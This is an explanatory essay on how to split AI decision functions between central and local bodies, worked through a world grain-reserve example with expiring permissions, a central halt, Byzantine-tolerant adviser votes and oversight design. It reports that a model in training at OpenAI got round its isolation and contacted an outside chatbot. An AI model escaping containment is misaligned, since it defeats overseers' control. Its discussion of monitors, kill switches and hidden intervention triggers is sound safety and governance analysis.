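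Central control does not reliably prevent gradual disempowerment either. A world authority without competitors could still hand more and more decisions to its AI for convenience, until its human members were approving plans they no longer understood. In both a coup and gradual disempowerment, people lose power because institutions can function without their cooperation. Somebody deliberately takes that power in a coup, but gradual disempowerment may leave no person holding it.

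### How experts rank the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their ratings. It ran over three rounds in late 2025, before the withdrawal of Fable 5.

Power centralisation ranked fourth for expected severity over the next five years, scoring 3.47 out of 5. The top three risks all scored 3.49, so the order among them means very little. When the experts each named the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were named more often, at 26.8%.

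The experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as they were and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Without new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

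These percentages are averages of opinion, and the survey's threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low. An event qualified if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, more than a million deaths, or a harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The survey's definition of power centralisation also included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so an expert could give it a high rating without expecting a coup.

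The comparison between the last two rows is more informative than the exact numbers. The experts expected precautions to reduce the danger from competition by more than half, but the danger from centralised power by only about two-fifths. One expert thought the danger from centralised power was so persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often also the best placed to benefit from it.

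## Designs that centralise some functions and distribute others

Using AI to make decisions involves at least six functions, and different bodies can perform them. For example, one body can have the power to halt 100 grain systems while others run them. The table shows what a central body adds to each function and what it puts at risk.

| Function | What a centre adds | What it endangers |
|---|---|---|
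| Setting rules | Agencies stop working against one another | A bad rule applies everywhere and may be slow to change |
| Sharing data | Everyone can use everyone's facts | One false report misleads all, and the owner learns who is vulnerable |
| Giving advice | Recommendations that fit together | Errors reach everyone, and second opinions disappear |
| Committing to action | Nobody can spoil the plan | Nobody can refuse a bad plan |
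| Halting | A spreading failure stops everywhere at once | A needless or malicious halt also hits everyone |
| Reviewing | One ruling can correct a fault for all | The centre may protect its own mistakes |

The danger is greater when one body performs several functions. For example, the department behind Robodebt raised the debts and could also delay the formal decisions people needed before they could appeal. Splitting the functions between two bodies creates a different danger, because they can give contradictory orders.

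### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger jet from Moscow and a cargo jet from Bergamo collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of the Swiss air traffic centre in Zurich. Each carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that works without ground equipment and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The table is based on the reconstruction in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

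| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the passenger jet to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the passenger jet to climb and the cargo jet to descend |
| 33 | The passenger jet's copilot points out the instruction to climb, and the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
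| 13 | The cargo crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not take it in |
| 8 | TCAS tells the passenger jet to climb faster |
| 0 | The jets collide, both still descending |

Either safeguard alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU concluded that the controller's order, though late, would have done so if TCAS had not reacted. If both crews had followed TCAS, one jet would have climbed while the other descended.

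According to a BFU passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the designers of TCAS required pilots to follow such an instruction even against a controller's orders. But the passenger jet's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and "partially contradictory".

Other safeguards failed because of maintenance in Zurich that night. The maintenance work had switched off a visual alert that would have appeared on the controller's screen about two and a half minutes before the collision, and the controller didn't know it was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, got an alert about two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by phone.

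The BFU recommended that pilots always follow TCAS unless doing so would be dangerous, whatever a controller tells them. Under this rule, the safeguard with the most recent data takes priority. The controller's screen could not have shown the cargo jet descending until 16 seconds after TCAS had instructed its crew to descend. The BFU also wanted TCAS to automatically send controllers the instructions it gives pilots, so that controllers would know when a crew had reason to disobey them.

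Any mixed arrangement needs a fixed order of priority that everyone knows and a quick way to tell whoever is overruled. The right priorities depend on the decision. An aircraft on a collision course cannot stop, so someone has to choose a direction. A grain agency can usually repeat last week's release while people sort out a disagreement, so an instruction to pause can safely take priority over an instruction to release more.

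### Permissions that expire

A centre can set limits and leave the decisions inside them to local systems. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose an architecture for AI agents in which every grant of authority has a defined scope, an expiry date and a way to revoke it. An agent that delegates a task can pass on no more authority than it has. For the grain agencies, such a design could work like this:

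1. The centre permits an agency's software to release up to 20,000 tonnes a week for the next two weeks.
2. The software chooses the amount from local data. If it asks another program to arrange part of the release, that program gets a smaller limit.
3. An official decides on any release above the limit.
4. Every week the centre renews the permission, changes it or lets it run out.
5. If the permission expires, the software stops and officials take over.

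The length of the permission is a trade-off. If it lasts T days and the centre renews it every R days, the software can keep working through any outage at the centre of up to T − R days. But if the centre cannot reach software it wants to stop, that software may run for up to T more days. With T = 14 and R = 7, the agency's software can keep working through a week's outage, but a faulty system that has lost contact could release 40,000 tonnes before it stops. Cutting T to eight days reduces that amount by almost half, but an outage of just over a day could then stop the software.

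A centre could threaten not to renew a country's permissions. The threat is much weaker if the permissions cover only what software may do unsupervised, because national officials can still release grain themselves. Sharma and Shah present an architecture without test results, so it is unknown how well such permissions would work across many organisations.

### OpenAI's central halt

OpenAI has built a similarly structured central halt for use within the company. In November 2026 it introduced Control Room, which can cut off any research job from the company's AI models. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Control Room gives each job an identification number, which the job sends with every request to a model. Before producing anything, the engine that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. After an order to stop a job, the engine refuses all further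 requests from it.

The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the engines store each permission and reuse it for up to that long instead of requesting a new one every time. The job's own program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the models, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains.

OpenAI's researchers write their own code and change it often, so a halt that depended on each experiment's code would be unreliable. But all their experiments use a small number of engines, and a check in those engines works even if an experiment's code is broken. Research can therefore stay decentralised while the halt is central. This works only if nobody can run a model without going through those engines, and OpenAI continually checks for that, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

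If Control Room fails, the engines reject every request. Control Room is a single point of failure by design, because OpenAI would rather lose research time than let a model run without a working way to halt it. The same choice would be bad for food supplies, where stopping everything can be as harmful as a wrong decision.

A fast halt also does little good if people hesitate to use it. In August 2026 OpenAI described a rule that, after an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). In September a model in training got round its isolation and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitoring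 system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. But the expected automatic stop did not happen, staff were confused about whether to end the run, and it continued for another two and a half hours.

As at Überlingen, the warning came in time but people were unsure what they had to do. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the halts were false alarms, so it is too early to tell whether the new system has solved this problem.

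### Votes that survive faulty advisers

The majority votes described earlier relied on a program to count them correctly. Advisers can instead exchange their answers directly, without a trusted counter, but a faulty adviser might then tell one agency to release grain and another to hold it. Computer scientists call such arbitrary misbehaviour a Byzantine fault, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

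Tolerating f faulty advisers takes at least 3f + 1 advisers in total. (Fewer can be enough if nobody can forge a message and every message arrives on time.) The reasoning for n advisers goes as follows:

1. Up to f advisers may never answer, so the group has to be able to decide once n − f of them agree.
2. Any two sets of n − f advisers have at least n − 2f members in common.
3. Two sets cannot settle on different answers if they have a sound adviser in common, because a sound adviser backs only one answer. This is certain only if n − 2f is greater than f.
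4. So n must be greater than 3f.

A group of seven advisers can tolerate two faulty members because five have to agree, and any two sets of five share at least three members, at least one of whom is not faulty.

If four of the seven run the same flawed model, that guarantee no longer holds, because all four can fail together. If the four give the same wrong answer, neither they nor the other three can reach five votes, and the group cannot decide. If an attacker controls the four, they can lead different agencies to act on different answers.

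Even when the guarantee holds, it ensures only that everyone acts on the same answer, which may be wrong. Sound advisers rarely produce identical forecasts, so a practical system would first agree on the list of forecasts and then take the median, the middle value. Suppose five sound advisers forecast a harvest of 98, 99, 100, 101 and 103 units, and two faulty ones forecast 140 and 150. The median is 101. But if four of the seven advisers share a flawed model and all forecast 110, the median is 110 whatever the other three forecast.

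A rule that no more than two of the seven advisers may use the same model would prevent this. The group would then need at least four different models and could tolerate the failure of any one of them. Four advisers, each using a different model, could also tolerate one failure (3 × 1 + 1 = 4). The other three advisers help only if some advisers fail for separate reasons, such as a broken connection. An agency that wants protection against flawed models should therefore count models rather than advisers.

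The advisers also need to stay independent. *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) reviews research on human groups, including a proposal to pay extra for forecasts that are right when the majority is wrong. This would give advisers a reason to differ from the majority.

### Many specialised services

Another way to avoid relying on one general agent is to divide the work into narrow tasks. In 2019 the researcher Eric Drexler proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which superintelligent abilities come from many coordinated services with bounded tasks.

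In the grain example, one service could estimate harvests from satellite images, another could forecast demand, and a third could plan shipping. A central planning service would combine their results into a recommendation. Each service would receive only the data it needed, and an agency could replace a bad demand forecaster without changing the other services. The central planning service would still affect every release, so the system would remain partly centralised, and that part would need the closest checking.

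The whole network might also become more capable than anyone intended. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that can together do what none can do alone. Tests of individual agents would not detect this. The researchers suggest watching for stable groups of agents that routinely solve problems beyond any member's ability.

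They propose four layers of protection: rules for the market in which agents trade services, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. Some of the market rules are quite specific:

- Each agent has an identity that it cannot forge, linked to a legal owner.
- An agent registers for a role, which determines the data and tools it can use. A harvest forecaster, for example, could not order a release.
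- Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent pays a deposit, which it loses if an independent overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- An agent pays a fee for harm to others, such as filling a shared database with repetitive text that makes searches slower and less accurate. The fee works like the toll on Pigou's narrow road.

They also want overseers to keep some intervention triggers secret, because a capable agent could stay just below a known limit. A halt has to reach any tasks the agent has passed to others, or the work will continue.

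Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates will let careful agents charge more, but this depends on whether customers care about safety and whether the certificates measure it well. An earlier paper led by Tomašev, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), suggests that agents for high-risk sectors may first need testing in a sealed environment. Food reserves would surely count as high-risk, though a sealed test cannot reproduce every effect of trade with real people.

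Many of these measures do not yet exist in finished form. The framework also needs central parts, such as the register of identities. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people or agents who captured those parts could disable the protections or use them as weapons.

### Overlapping authorities

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric governance, in which several authorities of different sizes govern the same problem and none has complete control. For example, a city, a country and an international body might all set rules on pollution. Each can act without waiting for the others and can copy what works elsewhere. If one authority fails, the others can keep working.

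*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of trade and environmental treaties to compare this approach with a single world body. Overlapping authorities can work against each other. For example, from 1987 the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are harmless to ozone but powerful greenhouse gases. Governments took almost three decades to agree on a correction. Taking part in many separate bodies is also expensive, which favours rich countries and companies.

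A central body can be more powerful and require fewer resources from participants, but it is slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a cut of 38%. A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, since the countries with the most to lose from strict rules may stay out. And it gives lobbyists a single target, although powerful lobbyists can manage many.

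Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one that is hard to replace could be worse than having many bodies. Their examples are bodies that govern countries and companies, not AI systems that make decisions, and they discuss too few cases to show which arrangement usually works better. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also favour a polycentric arrangement, with checks among people, states, companies and the AI systems themselves, but they assume the institutions of a liberal democracy, which some countries in a world grain system would lack.

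### Separating oversight from operation

A central overseer is less dangerous if it doesn't also run the system. If it did, it would have a reason to hide its own mistakes. An overseer that can halt releases but not order them is also less useful to anyone who wants to seize control. It could still threaten to halt one country's system, so its halts should expire unless a second body confirms them.

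OpenAI keeps most of these functions in-house. It trains the models, monitors them and operates the halt. Its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about moving a model to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This partly separates the people who build a model from those who approve it, but less than an outside body would.

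In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The same month, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight. That timetable is probably optimistic, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Both proposals involve common rules and checks but do not require a single operator.

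### A design for the grain reserves

The grain agencies could combine these ideas in a weekly cycle:

1. Each agency reports its stocks to a shared data pool, which also receives harvest estimates from two separate satellite surveys. Agencies see regional totals, and only the reviewers see each country's stocks.
2. Seven AI advisers each recommend a total release for the world. They submit their answers before seeing one another's.
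3. The median becomes the world total. Each agency's share of it is a percentage that governments renegotiate once a year. Basing the shares on reported stocks would reward agencies for hiding grain.
4. Each agency's own system adjusts its share by up to 20% for local reasons, such as damp wheat that has to move soon.
5. The agency commits to the release. An official can choose any other amount but must tell all the other agencies the same day.

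The 20% range lets agencies use local knowledge while limiting how far the total can depart from the plan. If the planned world total is one million tonnes, then even if every agency's software made the same mistake, the agencies would together release between 800,000 and 1.2 million tonnes. If 100 agencies with equal shares each went 20% above or below at random, the total would typically differ from the plan by only 2%.

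No adviser may share a model, a data centre or a home government with more than one other adviser. A single order from Washington could then remove at most two of the seven, leaving the five required for the vote. A public register would list what each adviser depends on, and inspectors would check it.

The agencies would also test how often advisers fail together, but real harvests provide too few cases. In 100 cases, two independent advisers, each wrong 10% of the time, would fail together once on average. They would also have an 8% chance of failing together three or more times, so that result would be weak evidence that their errors were linked. The agencies would need about a thousand simulated harvests, with false reports planted in some of them. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of error that its designers had thought of.

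If the advisers are unavailable, each agency's permission to use software lasts for up to two weeks. After that, officials follow a rule they can work out on paper. They release that week's average from the past five years, or half of it if the reserve is nearly empty. Officials need to practise this, but live drills would be expensive. In an earlier example, a country without advice wasted $10 million worth of grain a week, so a one-week drill each year in 100 countries would waste $1 billion worth. Officials could instead calculate the release by hand while the system continued to control releases, and send real manual orders to only a few warehouses.

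Any agency can switch off its own software at once. Three duty officers can each call for a worldwide halt. They work for separate bodies in different countries, none of which runs an adviser. Suppose each officer, independently of the others, calls for a halt in 5% of false alarms and fails to call for one in 10% of real emergencies.

| Who can order a halt | Needless halt in a false alarm | No halt in a real emergency |
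|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 14% | 0.1% |
| Any two of the three | 0.7% | 2.8% |

A day without advice would waste about $143 million across 100 countries, while a bad forecast that nobody stopped could cost $10 billion, as in the earlier example of expensive bread. At these figures, it is better to let any one officer order a halt unless false alarms outnumber real emergencies by more than about 14 to 1. One officer can therefore halt all automatic releases for a day, but extending the halt requires two officers. During a halt, agencies follow the paper rule and people still get food.

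The order of priority is public. A halt overrides any release by software, and a national official can override both. The centre can never force a country to release grain. A separate review panel hears from every agency that a change would affect, must decide before the next weekly release, and publishes its rulings.

### What the design costs

If one adviser for the whole world cost $10 million a year, seven would cost $70 million. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing being monitored. At that rate, monitoring the seven advisers would cost up to $14 million. Two human forecasters in each country, at $100,000 each, would add $20 million. The total would be up to $104 million, or $94 million more than a single adviser. Spending that extra $94 million a year would pay for itself if it prevented one $10 billion mistake about every 106 years.

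This sum leaves out the inspectors, duty officers and review panel, the loss when an agency departs from a plan that was right, and the time the process takes. Seven advisers have to finish before anyone can act, and a dispute may take most of the week. That is acceptable for weekly grain releases but would be too slow for two aircraft half a minute from a collision.

No amount of spending would prevent every failure. A false report that both satellite surveys missed could still mislead all seven advisers. The design also lets each government overrule the plan, which protects a country from a bad central decision but lets it hoard during a famine. Governments could agree on penalties for hoarding, but a body strong enough to enforce them against a large exporter would have some of the power that the design is meant to keep from the centre.
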